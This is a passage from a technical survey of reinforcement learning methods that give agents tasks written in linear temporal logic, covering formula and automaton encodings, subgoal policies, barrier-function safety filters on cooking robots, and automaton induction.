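One such description is the LTL formula itself, which the policy in *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) receives as its task. After each step, a procedure called progression reduces the formula to what remains to be satisfied. Constructing an automaton involves the same kind of reduction, but progression does it one step at a time during the run, so the automaton doesn't have to be built in advance. In the delivery example, the empty label leaves the formula unchanged. The label {c} satisfies the second half of the formula, leaving ¬o U a. This becomes "true" if {a} follows, or "false" if {o} comes first.

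The policy receives the formula as a tree. In "start", the tree has nine nodes: an "and" at the top, two "until" branches below it, and the negations and propositions below those. After {c}, four nodes are left. A graph neural network converts the tree into a vector. It gives each node a vector for its symbol, then repeatedly mixes that vector with those of the node's neighbours, so information from the whole tree spreads to every node.

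The same policy can take any formula over its propositions as input. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested theirs on sets of up to about 10³⁹ different tasks. However, the network has to learn from rewards what "until" and "and" mean. To make this easier, they first train it on LTL formulas outside the environment, which they report reduces the experience the agent needs afterwards.

LTL2Action rewards the agent only when the formula becomes "true". This never happens for tasks without an end, such as □◇h, so the agent can't learn them.

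### The whole automaton

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2024) encodes the automaton instead of the formula. In the delivery example, the automaton is a graph with five nodes and seven labelled arrows, not counting arrows from a node to itself. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own method with this earlier one, describes the earlier method as having two stages. An encoder first learns to convert automata, and combinations of automata, into vectors called embeddings. The policy then trains on these embeddings together with its observations.

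This encoder doesn't have to learn the temporal operators, because the translation has already turned them into arrows. It still has to learn what the arrows imply, for example that {c} makes progress in "start" but not in "c fetched". It can't represent tasks that never end, because it works with finite automata.

The policy's only information about the task comes from the embedding. If two tasks that require different behaviour have the same embedding, further training cannot teach the policy to distinguish them. In 2025, Yalcinkaya and colleagues followed up with a method for producing provably correct embeddings, so that a policy trained on them can be optimal.

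### The steps still to come

The policy can also receive a plan, which lists steps that would complete the task. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), each subgoal's policy also takes the list of later subgoals as input. The agent first practises single subgoals, then sequences of two, and so on, moving up when its success rate passes a threshold. At each level it generates several random sequences and practises the one for which it expects the lowest return. Abate and colleagues note that this method covers only a small part of LTL.

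Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, extended the idea to all of LTL. Their method works in four steps:

1. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. It searches for every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. For a task with an end, the cycle is just the accepting state with an arrow back to itself.
3. For each step on a path, it lists the labels that move the automaton forward and the labels to avoid because they lead somewhere else.
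4. A learned value function scores each of these sequences from the robot's current position. The policy follows the best one until the automaton state changes, and then the method chooses again.

In "start", the delivery task has two sequences: reach {a} and then {c}, or reach {c} and then {a}. Both avoid {o} throughout. In "c fetched", the only sequence is to reach {a} while avoiding {o}.

Each label has its own learned vector. For each step of the plan, the network adds up the vectors of the labels to reach, does the same for the labels to avoid, passes each sum through a small network, and joins the two results into one vector. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time, then combines the step vectors into a single vector for the whole plan. The policy receives this vector together with its observation.

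The rule for what to avoid can be too strict. On the way to a, the label {c} leads to "c fetched", which isn't on the path, so the robot must avoid c, even though fetching c early would do no harm. In the version of the task with a cancellation, the rule would even require the robot to avoid the cancellation, which it can't control.

Some endless tasks need an extra kind of action. For example, the task "eventually stay at the charging station forever", or ◇□h, lets the robot begin its permanent stay at any time. The automaton therefore has an optional jump, and the policy decides when to take it. After the jump, the robot violates the task if it leaves the station.

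DeepLTL trains on random sequences of steps instead of formulas, so the network never has to learn the temporal operators. It learns how to reach some labels while avoiding others, and how a later step should affect the current one. Discounting favours short routes, which Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge can make success slightly less likely. Discounting only the visits to accepting states, and not the steps in between, would limit this loss, but then reaching label a in five hundred steps would be worth as much as reaching it in five.

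The main drawback of DeepLTL is its search. In the worst case, the size of a Büchi automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and DeepLTL also has to list the paths through the automaton. A task with ten packages that can be handled in any order has 10! = 3,628,800 paths from the start.

### Boolean formulas in place of labels

DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each label, so it treats {crate, vase} as unrelated to {crate} and {vase}. This makes little difference in the corridor, where at most one proposition holds at a time, but it is a problem when several hold at once.

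*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) replaces the lists of labels with short Boolean formulas. For example, with four propositions a, b, c and d, the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become the single formula a ∧ ¬c. A graph network encodes each formula, and a recurrent network combines the sequence. The policy can then reuse what it learned about a and about b when it has to achieve both. The network has to learn "and", "or" and "not", but it still doesn't have to learn temporal operators.

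The method was tested on a chessboard where the agent moves as the white king. Each of the five propositions corresponds to a black piece and holds on every square that piece occupies or attacks. The method did better than DeepLTL on six of seven groups of finite tasks, though most of the differences were small, and the largest was 83% against 69%. On two of three groups of endless tasks, it succeeded 86% and 77% of the time, compared with 40% and 36% for DeepLTL. These averages are over five training runs that varied widely, with standard deviations between 28 and 49 percentage points. A Transformer that had to learn from the lists of labels how the propositions interact did worse than DeepLTL on all the finite tasks.

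*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same title, developed the idea into a method called StructLTL. It finds the shortest equivalent formula with an algorithm from circuit design. The encoder follows the structure of the formula, first combining the propositions inside each "and" and then combining the results with "or". An attention mechanism adds information from later steps to the current one, with nearer steps usually counting for more. StructLTL also relaxes the rule for avoiding labels. The robot now has to avoid only labels that make the task impossible or undo progress, so it may pick up c on the way to a.

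One test environment was a simulated warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions, and several propositions can hold at once. One task was to pick up a crate and put it down in region B, without putting it down earlier. StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time, DeepLTL 67%, and LTL2Action 41%.

In another experiment, Jackermeier and colleagues trained the methods on combinations of at most two propositions and tested them on combinations of three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. DeepLTL was weakest when the robot had to bring both a crate and a vase to a region and then put them down there.

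StructLTL uses the same search as DeepLTL, so it also has to spend time listing paths. For sequences of two to twelve steps in the warehouse, building the automaton took about 0.35 to 0.42 seconds, and generating the formulas took at most 0.013 seconds. The program does this once per task, and the policy then needs about 0.0002 seconds for each decision.

### Automaton states with a meaning

Abate and colleagues avoid the search by using a newer kind of translation that gives every automaton state formulas describing what remains to be done. Their method, SemLTL, builds an automaton state only when the robot reaches it.

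Each state contains two formulas. The main formula is the remaining task, as in LTL2Action, and the second tracks recurring obligations. For □◇h, the main formula never changes. The second is ◇h, which becomes true and then resets each time the robot reaches the charging station. The agent earns a reward each time, so SemLTL can also learn tasks that never end.

LTL2Action uses a network to interpret a formula, while SemLTL computes most of the interpretation by fixed rules. Its main quantity is trueness, a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. SemLTL replaces each temporal part of the formula with a variable and finds the share of true-or-false combinations that make the result true. The delivery formula becomes x₁ ∧ x₂, which is true in one of four combinations, so its trueness is 0.25. After {c}, only one variable remains, which is true in one of two combinations, so the trueness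 rises to 0.5.

The policy receives the change in trueness that each possible label would cause:

| Label | In "start" | In "c fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| {c} | +0.25 | 0 |
| {o} | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| empty | 0 | 0 |

In "start", these numbers show that fetching either package would be progress and touching the obstacle would be a setback. In "c fetched", they show that going back to c gains nothing. These numbers cover only the next label, so SemLTL also gives each pair of propositions a number that estimates how much the second will matter once the first has come true. In "start", this number is 1 for a after c and 0 for c after c.

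Trueness is only an approximation. The formula ◇r ∧ □¬r requires r both to happen and never to happen, yet its trueness is 0.25, the same as for two tasks the robot can easily do together. The input also needs a number for every possible label, which becomes a problem if many propositions can hold in any combination.

Abate and colleagues compared SemLTL with DeepLTL and LTL2Action in two standard environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers between coloured zones, guided by distance sensors. The researchers used a harder version, with eight colours instead of four.

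On small tasks from earlier work, SemLTL and DeepLTL had similar success rates, with 98% each in LetterWorld and 92% and 93%, respectively, in ZoneEnv. LTL2Action reached 67% in LetterWorld and 52% in ZoneEnv. On a group of larger LetterWorld tasks, whose automata averaged 1,072 states, SemLTL succeeded 91% of the time and built only about seven of these states per run. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL had not produced an action after ten minutes. On similar ZoneEnv tasks, whose automata had 1,162 states, SemLTL reached 79% and LTL2Action 39%, while DeepLTL again ran out of time.

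Whether DeepLTL can finish its search depends on how many paths the automaton contains, not simply on how many states it has. It ran out of time on endless tasks with 38 states on average, but completed the search on others with 45 to 49. On one group of ZoneEnv tasks where the search was feasible, DeepLTL outperformed SemLTL, 98% to 93%.

### One subgoal at a time

Guo and colleagues' method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy much less information. It also builds the automaton and searches for paths to an accepting cycle, but the policy receives only the current step. In "c fetched", the step is to reach {a} while avoiding {o}. In "start", there are two possible steps, one for each package, and GenZ-LTL uses learned value functions to choose between them.

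The simplest input is a list of bits, with one bit per proposition for the subgoal and one bit per possible combination of propositions for what to avoid. Three propositions require 3 + 8 = 11 bits, and ten require 1,034. For robots with suitable sensors, Guo and colleagues remove most of this input. Suppose a robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. If its subgoal is blue and it must avoid green and yellow, the policy receives the blue readings as "distance to the goal" and the smaller of the green and yellow readings in each direction as "distance to what must be avoided". The policy then needs no information about colours, and the task is always to reach one thing and avoid another.

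Training is simple because the agent practises random single subgoals. To handle avoidance, GenZ-LTL learns a second value function that estimates the worst violation ahead, and uses it to train the policy under the constraint that no violations occur. The weight of this constraint varies with the robot's situation. The other methods instead deduct reward for a violation or withhold the reward for success.

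Guo and colleagues tested the methods on eight tasks in LetterWorld and eight in ZoneEnv. Half of the tasks came from Jackermeier and Abate, and Guo and colleagues wrote the other half to be harder. The table gives average success rates from five training runs:

| Tasks | Automaton embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, existing | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, harder | 82% | 76% | 95% |
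| ZoneEnv, existing | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, harder | 70% | 87% | 98% |

LTL2Action came last in all four groups. Guo and colleagues attribute the losses on the harder tasks to differences from training. The encoder for the automaton embeddings had trained on a fixed range of automata, and DeepLTL had trained only on sequences up to a certain length. A policy that receives one subgoal at a time avoids this problem, because a long task consists of the same kind of steps as a short one.

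The difference in safety was largest on endless tasks, which Guo and colleagues ran for ten times as long as the training episodes. In two ZoneEnv tasks that required the robot to visit some colours repeatedly and never enter others, GenZ-LTL violated the constraint in 7% and 3% of runs, compared with 39% and 38% for DeepLTL.

GenZ-LTL can also drop a subgoal. In one test, the robot had to reach either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta zone, without entering yellow first. The blue and green zones didn't overlap, so the first option was impossible, but it looked better because those zones were closer. The other methods got stuck, while GenZ-LTL dropped that option after a time limit and sent the robot to the magenta zone.

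### The dispute over looking ahead

Critics call this approach myopic because the policy doesn't know what comes after the current subgoal. Guo and colleagues also call their own method myopic and acknowledge that it can fail on a task that is possible. They argue that the main difficulty in new tasks is the number of combinations of propositions, not the structure of the formula.

Their experiments don't settle the matter. In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, reaching one subgoal doesn't remove another, so a poor order usually only adds steps. There is some sign of this on the four existing ZoneEnv tasks, where DeepLTL's successful runs averaged 220 steps and GenZ-LTL's averaged 255. On the harder tasks, DeepLTL averaged 505 steps and GenZ-LTL 409, so looking ahead saved steps only where the sequences resembled those in training.

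Jackermeier and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that a poor order can make the task impossible. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear, so a robot that needs both colours must go to green first. They used four tasks to test this:

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and green, in either order | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| Purple or red, then green | 49% | 77% | 95% |
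| Yellow before any red, then green; also purple | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| Red, then yellow, then green without entering red; also purple | 13% | 47% | 81% |

The first task has almost the same form as the delivery example. GenZ-LTL receives "reach purple" and "reach green" as separate subgoals, and neither contains the information that purple removes green. If it chooses whichever colour looks easier to reach, it will be right about half the time when the zones are placed randomly, which fits the 51%.

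On five other tasks in the same environment, where the order mattered less, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92% to 100% of runs and StructLTL in 93% to 99%. GenZ-LTL also needed fewer steps on all five. One reason is the simplified sensor input. Without it, GenZ-LTL was slower than StructLTL on all five tasks, and its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on two of them. The simplification requires separate, identical sensor readings for each proposition, which the warehouse doesn't provide. GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 6% of runs on the warehouse's crate task, but it did better than StructLTL on one of the ten warehouse tasks, with 93% against 80%.

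Each group's method did best in that group's own tests, and the methods differ in more than whether they look ahead, so a comparison within StructLTL is more informative. When Jackermeier and colleagues removed all later steps from its input and left the rest unchanged, the policy learned quickly at first, but its performance levelled off below that of the full version.

They also found that looking ahead doesn't have to make long tasks harder. They trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two steps, and it still did better than the other methods when tested on sequences of up to twelve steps. The weakness that Guo and colleagues found in DeepLTL may therefore come from how it encodes a sequence.

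Abate and colleagues demonstrate a different kind of failure in a small grid world with two rooms, each containing a parcel. One room also contains a hammer and the other a wrench. One-way conveyor belts lead into the rooms, so the robot can't come back out. Half the time its task is to get a parcel and then the hammer, and otherwise it is to get a parcel and then the wrench. In both cases, the first subgoal is "parcel". A policy that receives only this subgoal has no information about which room to choose, so it can't succeed more than half the time. SemLTL quickly learned to choose the right room. Without the numbers for pairs of propositions, it also reached only 50%.

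A better meta-policy could prevent the mistake with the purple zones, because the robot there has to choose between two subgoals. It would need to score whole sequences of skills, as DiRL does, instead of each subgoal separately. In the conveyor world there is only one subgoal to choose, and the mistake is in how the robot reaches it. The coffee station example has the same problem, but there it leads to a detour instead of a dead end. The designer can either define a separate subgoal for the parcel in each room, so that the meta-policy can choose between them, or give the skill information about what comes next.

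## What happens when the parts are combined on real robots?

The experiments described so far took place in simulation. On a physical robot, positions are continuous, a collision can damage the arm, and sensor data must be used to determine whether each proposition is true. In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration under these conditions, with two robots that cook and serve hot dogs.

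A Jaco arm cooks the hot dog. It turns on the grill, puts a sausage on it, returns to its home position and waits five minutes. It then moves the sausage to a bun, adds ketchup, turns off the grill and returns to its home position again. A second robot, a Baxter, serves the hot dog once it is ready and a customer has arrived. A green plate in the serving area represents the customer. A motion-capture system tracks the plates, the grill and the ketchup, and a webcam with an object detector recognises a finished hot dog. No sensor tracks the sausage or the bun, so the program infers their positions from the objects it does track.

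The controller has three parts. An automaton supplies the rewards, a neural network trained on those rewards proposes movements, and a filter corrects movements that would violate the task's constraints.

### Scoring a formula with a number

Li and colleagues write the task in truncated LTL, which Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. In that earlier paper, a Baxter robot learned to place toast. Truncated LTL describes finite runs, so "always" means "until the run ends". Each proposition has the form f(s) > 0, where f computes a number from the environment's state s. For example, "the gripper is in region A" becomes d − (distance from the gripper to the centre of A) > 0, where d is the region's radius.

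These numbers give every formula a score called robustness. As in signal temporal logic, it is positive for a satisfied formula and negative for a violated one, and its size shows by how much. The rules for computing it are short:

- For a proposition f(s) > 0, the robustness is f(s).
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value along the run, and "always" takes the smallest.

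Suppose the formula is "eventually s < 4" and s takes the values 7, 5 and 4.5. The proposition scores −3, −1 and −0.5, so the robustness is −0.5, just short of satisfying the formula. If s then falls to 3, the robustness rises to 1. The agent can tell from the robustness that it is getting closer, whereas a true-or-false score would be the same at 7 and 4.5.

The scores depend on units. A single formula can combine a distance, a switch angle and a gripper opening between 0 and 1, and the "and" rule compares these numbers directly. The designer's choice of scale therefore affects which condition the agent works on first.

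### From a recipe to a reward

Li and colleagues define templates for common actions, such as grasping an object or moving it from one place to another, and combine them, so the designer doesn't have to write the whole recipe as one long formula. The template for grasping, for example, requires the robot to eventually reach the object with the gripper open and to eventually close the gripper, but not before reaching the object.

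They also write down general knowledge, such as "the gripper cannot be both open and closed" and "the arm stays in the safe region", and join it to the task with "and". This removes arrows the robot could never follow, such as the one in the grasping automaton that goes straight from start to finish and would require the gripper to be open and closed at the same moment. Software can also check whether the task contradicts the general knowledge before training begins. The finished automaton has 22 nodes and 43 arrows for cooking, and 8 nodes and 22 arrows for serving.

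Each arrow carries a condition on the environment's state. After every step, the agent's reward is the robustness of the most nearly satisfied condition among the arrows that lead forward:

r = max over arrows (u → u′) of ρ(s′, condition on the arrow)

Here ρ is the robustness, u is the current automaton state, and s′ is the environment's state after the step. The maximum leaves out arrows from a node to itself and arrows to the "violated" state.

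In the paper's navigation example, a robot must visit region A or B, then C, and never enter D. Suppose each region has a radius of 1 and the robot is 5 from the centre of A, 3 from B and 6 from D. "In A and not in D" scores the smaller of −4 and 5, which is −4. "In B and not in D" scores −2. The reward is the larger of the two scores, −2, and it rises to −1.5 if the robot moves half a unit towards B.

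The 2017 method of Li, Ma and Belta gave a reward only when the automaton changed state, while this one gives feedback at every step. But the feedback always points toward the nearer region, and in the navigation example the trained policy goes there. The nearer region can be the wrong choice for the task as a whole, as it was for the greedy robot in the corridor.

The reward leaves out conditions that the robot can't influence. For example, Baxter can't make a customer appear. If an automaton state has only conditions like this, the reward is minus the size of the robot's action, which teaches the robot to keep still.

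Each robot has one policy network for all stages of its task. The network receives the automaton state and 45 numbers, which cover the position and orientation of the gripper and the five tracked objects, the gripper's opening, the angle of the grill switch, and the probability that a hot dog is ready. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that automaton-based methods usually represent the state as an ordered index, which does little to help learning. Their alternative, like LTL2Action, encodes the remaining formula as a graph, and they built a physical platform for testing it on stacking and clean-up tasks.

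### The smallest correction

The policy's output goes through a filter before it reaches the robot. The filter uses a control barrier function h(s), which is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it isn't. For a robot at position x that must not pass 10, h = 10 − x. The filter requires every step to satisfy

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) · h(sₜ)

where α is a parameter between 0 and 1. A single step can therefore use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. Applying the rule t times gives h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ · h(s₀), so if α is less than 1, a robot that starts with a positive margin always keeps one. With α = 0 the robot may never come closer to the limit, and with α = 1 it may go right up to it in one step.

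If the policy proposes action a, the filter looks for the smallest correction ā such that a + ā satisfies the rule:

minimise ‖ā‖² subject to h(next state after a + ā) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

Suppose the robot is at position 8, the limit is 10, α is 0.2, and the policy proposes a step of 1.0. The calculation is as follows:

1. The current margin is h = 10 − 8 = 2.
2. After the step, the margin must be at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.
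3. With the correction, the new margin is 10 − (8 + 1.0 + ā) = 1 − ā.
4. The rule 1 − ā ≥ 1.6 gives ā ≤ −0.6, and the smallest such correction is −0.6.
5. The robot moves 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, to position 8.4.

If the policy keeps proposing 1.0, the next two steps are 0.32 and 0.256, and the robot approaches 10 without reaching it. The filter doesn't change a proposed step of 0.3 or any step away from the limit. The original step of 1.0 would also have been safe, since it would have ended at 9. The barrier rule is therefore stricter than "don't cross the limit on this step", but it makes the robot slow down in advance.

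The filter has to predict where an action will take the robot. Li and colleagues use a simple linear model of how the gripper moves and opens, and assume that collisions depend on the gripper's position but not its orientation. They also limit the size of the correction. If that limit were 0.5 in the example, no permitted correction would satisfy the rule, so the guarantee holds only if the limit is large enough.

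### Constraints that change during the task

The program builds the barrier function for each automaton state by taking the condition on the arrow to "violated" and reversing its sign. In the navigation example, the condition for a violation is initially "in C or in D", because the robot must not enter C before it has visited A or B. Once the robot has visited A, the condition is only "in D", so the filter allows the robot into C, which is now its goal.

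In this way, a safety rule can depend on progress through the task, which the basic Logical Options Framework doesn't allow. For the task "visit A, B and C in this order and never return to one", the filter first blocks B and C. After the robot visits A, the filter blocks A and C.

To avoid restricting the robot too much, the filter considers only the violation closest to happening. In the initial state of the navigation example, it blocks only the nearer of C and D. In principle, a long step away from D could therefore end in C. Li and colleagues note that a designer can instead apply all the constraints at once, which restricts the robot more but prevents violations everywhere.

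### Steering the agent towards a goal

A barrier function keeps the robot away from places but doesn't lead it anywhere. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, a precursor of the hot-dog study, add a control Lyapunov function for this purpose. This is a function V that is zero at a goal and grows with the distance from it. The controller looks for actions that make V shrink at a minimum rate:

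dV/dt ≤ −c · V

In this system, V is the squared distance to the goal. At a distance of 4, V is 16, and a robot heading straight for the goal at speed v changes V at a rate of −8v. If c = 0.5, the robot must move at a speed of at least 1. At a distance of 2, V is 4 and the required speed is only 0.5, so the robot can slow down as it approaches.

The automaton selects the goal. The program finds the forward arrow whose condition is closest to being satisfied, then the point where that condition has the highest robustness, which is usually the centre of a region. The robot's action is the sum of the policy's proposed action, a barrier correction for safety and a Lyapunov term for reaching the goal. If the safety and goal requirements conflict, safety takes priority because the program can relax the Lyapunov requirement for a large penalty.

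Li and Belta tested this on a simulated wheeled robot. It had to reach goal 1 or 2, then goal 3, and stay inside a channel until it got there. Two obstacles moved near the channel, and neither the barrier nor the Lyapunov function accounted for their motion. The researchers trained the policy alone, with the barrier, with the Lyapunov function, and with both.

All four versions reached similar returns. The Lyapunov function sped up early learning but made it less stable, because it pulled the robot towards the nearest goal even when an obstacle was in the way. The barrier kept the robot inside the channel throughout training, while the versions without it learned to stay inside only gradually.

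The Lyapunov function and the barrier can also work against each other. In one run without a learned policy, the nearest goal lay outside the channel. The Lyapunov function drove the robot to the border, where the barrier stopped it and it got stuck. With a trained policy added, the robot turned away near the border and went to the other permitted goal.

Li and Belta then evaluated each version in 20 trials, with the barrier always on. The versions trained with the barrier succeeded more often. Those trained without it had sometimes learned to leave the channel to get past obstacles, and got stuck at the border when the barrier stopped them. The results also depended noticeably on parameters that Li and Belta had to tune by hand, including the limits on each part of the action. They recommend wide limits for the barrier and narrow ones for the Lyapunov term, preferably shrinking as the policy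 improves. The hot-dog system keeps the barrier but has no Lyapunov function.

### How the cooking robots performed

Li and colleagues trained both robots entirely in simulation, for six hours on the cooking task and three on the serving task. Each episode began with the plates and the ketchup in random positions and the automaton in a random state. The robot could therefore practise adding ketchup before it had learned to turn on the grill. The researchers ran the trained policies directly on the physical arms.

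They compared four training variants for each robot: the automaton alone, the automaton with the barrier filter, the automaton with the general knowledge, and the automaton with both. They also trained two kinds of policy to imitate a human operator, using 200 demonstrations per robot recorded by remote control in simulation. Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the operator's actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the operator's. They ran each trained policy for 30 trials of up to 400 steps and counted a trial as a success if its robustness for the whole task was positive.

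The article plots the success rates in a bar chart, and the text gives only their order. The barrier filter noticeably improved the results for both robots. General knowledge also helped, especially with serving, where the automaton has more branches to remove. *Robot Reinforcement*, Sheeley's account of the study for Boston University, confirms that both robots did best with both the filter and general knowledge.

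Neither imitation method completed the cooking task. GAIL had slightly more success with serving, while behaviour cloning failed there too. GAIL's movements resembled the operator's but were too inaccurate to achieve positive robustness. The comparison leaves open whether imitation can work for such tasks, because 200 demonstrations are few and the other policies practised for hours on the measure that determined success.

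During training with the filter, the smallest barrier value stayed above zero, so the robots never violated a safety constraint. Without the filter, the program ended the episode at each violation and deducted reward. Violations became less severe, but the robots still had to commit them to learn. Li and colleagues think this partly explains the difference in success rates, since the policy trained with the filter didn't have to learn what to avoid and its episodes weren't cut short.

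This is good evidence that the filter works when its model of the robot is correct, but weaker evidence that it works on a physical arm, whose movements can differ from the model. The article doesn't specify whether the 30 trials took place in simulation or on the arms. It provides a video of the policies running on the physical robots but no separate success rate for them. Sheeley describes the study as a proof of concept, which fits this evidence.

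### Testing one stage at a time

Because the automaton state is an input to the policy, the researchers could set it by hand and test each stage separately. At regular intervals during training, they set the automaton to each state and ran the latest policy 30 times, for up to 100 steps with Baxter and 200 with the Jaco. They measured how often the robot met the condition for leaving that state and how long it took. In Baxter's waiting state, where the robot can't cause the transition itself, they measured how often it stayed still.

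The tests showed large differences between the stages of the recipe:

- The arm learned to reach its home position most easily, followed by picking up the sausage and putting it down.
- It took longer to start making progress on turning the grill on and off. The reward for these stages changes only when the switch moves, so the arm first had to find the switch by chance. After that it improved quickly, because the grill was always in the same place.
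- Applying the ketchup took the most steps and had a lower final success rate than the other stages. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large changes in the gripper's position and orientation.

A designer can use such results to start more training episodes in the weak stages. If an ordinary policy trained on the whole recipe failed to produce a hot dog, that failure would not show which stage needed more practice.

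The test doesn't measure whether each stage leaves the arm and the food where the next one needs them. Small failure rates also compound. If each of the seven learned stages (the eighth is the five-minute wait) succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole recipe would succeed only about 70% of the time.

### What the study left open

The policy plans a path for the gripper without accounting for the arm's joints. This made the transfer from simulation easy, but the result depends on how closely the arm can follow the path. The linear model has the same drawback. Barrier functions can handle many nonlinear systems, and Li and colleagues propose a version that controls the joints directly.

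The reward can also cause problems when an automaton has cycles, because it encourages the robot to leave its current state without measuring progress through the whole task. The researchers suggest a potential-based reward, which depends on changes in a measure of overall progress, so that the robot gains nothing by going round a loop.

The automaton can also grow rapidly as the task and the general knowledge become more complex, which complicates the reward. The proposed solution is to run several small automata side by side, for example one per template, and give the policy the state of each.

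### Later work on hardware

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work. Methods that give a policy an encoding of the whole task have mostly been limited to navigation. Methods that learn from recorded demonstrations have been used on physical robots more often, including arms that carry out multi-stage tasks and a four-legged robot that navigates indoors.

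*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, by Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), uses an automaton much as the hot-dog study does. For each automaton state, the program collects the subgoals that lead forward and the conditions that lead to failure. A single policy receives the current subgoals. To learn more from failed attempts, training relabels them as if the place the robot reached had been its goal.

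The method learns a second function that predicts whether an action will lead to a safety violation at any later time, and the policy chooses the best action among those predicted to be safe. The researchers deployed it on a six-jointed arm in a cluttered space like the inside of a cabinet. Learning the safety function, rather than relying on a model of the robot's movements, makes the method easier to apply to unfamiliar systems, but a prediction error can lead the policy to choose an unsafe action.

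*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that slowed learning with the grill switch. If a proposition records only whether a light is on or off, its robustness is −1 for every run in which the light stays off, so a robot that barely misses the switch gets the same score as one that moves in the opposite direction.

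Their solution uses demonstrations of single behaviours. A policy learns to propose several short movements, and a second network learns which propositions are likely to hold at the next change of label. The automaton then scores each movement by the average value of the states it might lead to, where a state n transitions from acceptance has the value γⁿ.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is two transitions from finishing, so its current state is worth 0.81 and the next one 0.9. If a movement has a 70% chance of advancing the automaton and otherwise leaves it unchanged, it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.873. A movement with a 20% chance scores 0.828, so the robot chooses the first. After each movement, the controller updates the automaton and compares new proposals.

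Zoellner and colleagues used a physical UR5e arm to record 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers, pouring into one or both of two bowls, and putting the box down. They then tested five formulas not used in training, running 20 trials for each of the first four and 5 for the fifth. The fifth required the arm to keep pouring into the left and right bowls in turn, and it completed three full cycles in all five trials. Across the tests, the method did substantially better than a controller that ranked proposals from the same kind of policy by robustness.

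Their system still uses robustness when a constraint involves a distance or an angle. If the designer adds such a constraint at run time, the controller uses a learned model of the robot to adjust the chosen movement and increase its robustness. In three simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 14% to 92.7%, where success means completing the task while respecting the constraint.

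The controller looks only one label change ahead, so Zoellner and colleagues don't guarantee that it will satisfy every formula. It also predicts each proposition separately, which can give wrong probabilities when an arrow requires a particular combination of propositions. A new task can use only propositions that the designer defined before training and for which the labelling function already works.

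## Can the logic layer itself be learned?

A designer specified all the automata described so far by writing a formula or drawing the graph. Researchers can mean several things by a "learned" logic layer. Sometimes the automaton is fixed and the agent learns only which skill to run in each automaton state, as in the Q-learning version of the Logical Options Framework. Sometimes a program infers the automaton from demonstrations or from the agent's own successes and failures. Sometimes a language model writes the logic as a program, which other software then checks.

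When the agent learns only which skills to choose, the designer still specifies the task. An inferred or generated automaton must be built from another source of information about the task, and it can include only what that source reveals.

### Inferring an automaton from the agent's own runs

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) presents ISA, a method in which an agent learns an automaton and its skills at the same time. A designer must still supply the propositions and the labelling function. The environment signals when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, but the agent isn't given a description of the task.

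ISA reduces each run to a trace, which is the sequence of labels the agent encountered. The outcome of the run determines how the automaton has to treat the trace:

- A goal trace comes from a run that completed the task. The automaton must end in its accepting state.
- A dead-end trace comes from a run that ended in failure. The automaton must end in a rejecting state, like the "violated" node in the delivery task.
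- An incomplete trace comes from a run that has not ended. The automaton must end in neither of these states.

A program then searches for the automaton with the fewest states that classifies every stored trace correctly. It uses ILASP, a system that finds logic rules to fit a set of examples. The search begins with a start state and an accepting state, plus a rejecting state if any traces are dead ends. Whenever no automaton of the current size fits the traces, the program adds a state.

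The agent uses the current automaton until a run contradicts it. This happens if the agent completes the task while the automaton is not in its accepting state, if a run fails while the automaton is not in its rejecting state, or if the automaton reaches either state too early. The program adds the trace of that run to the collection as a counterexample and searches again.

### Three traces from the delivery task

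Suppose the robot has to fetch c and then a, with no cancellations and no obstacle. The traces below leave out empty labels, which don't matter here.

1. ISA waits for the first success before it learns anything. The robot eventually reaches c and then a by chance, which gives the goal trace ⟨{c}, {a}⟩. Two states are enough to fit this trace, with one arrow from "start" to "finished". The condition on the arrow can be either c or a, and the program happens to choose a.
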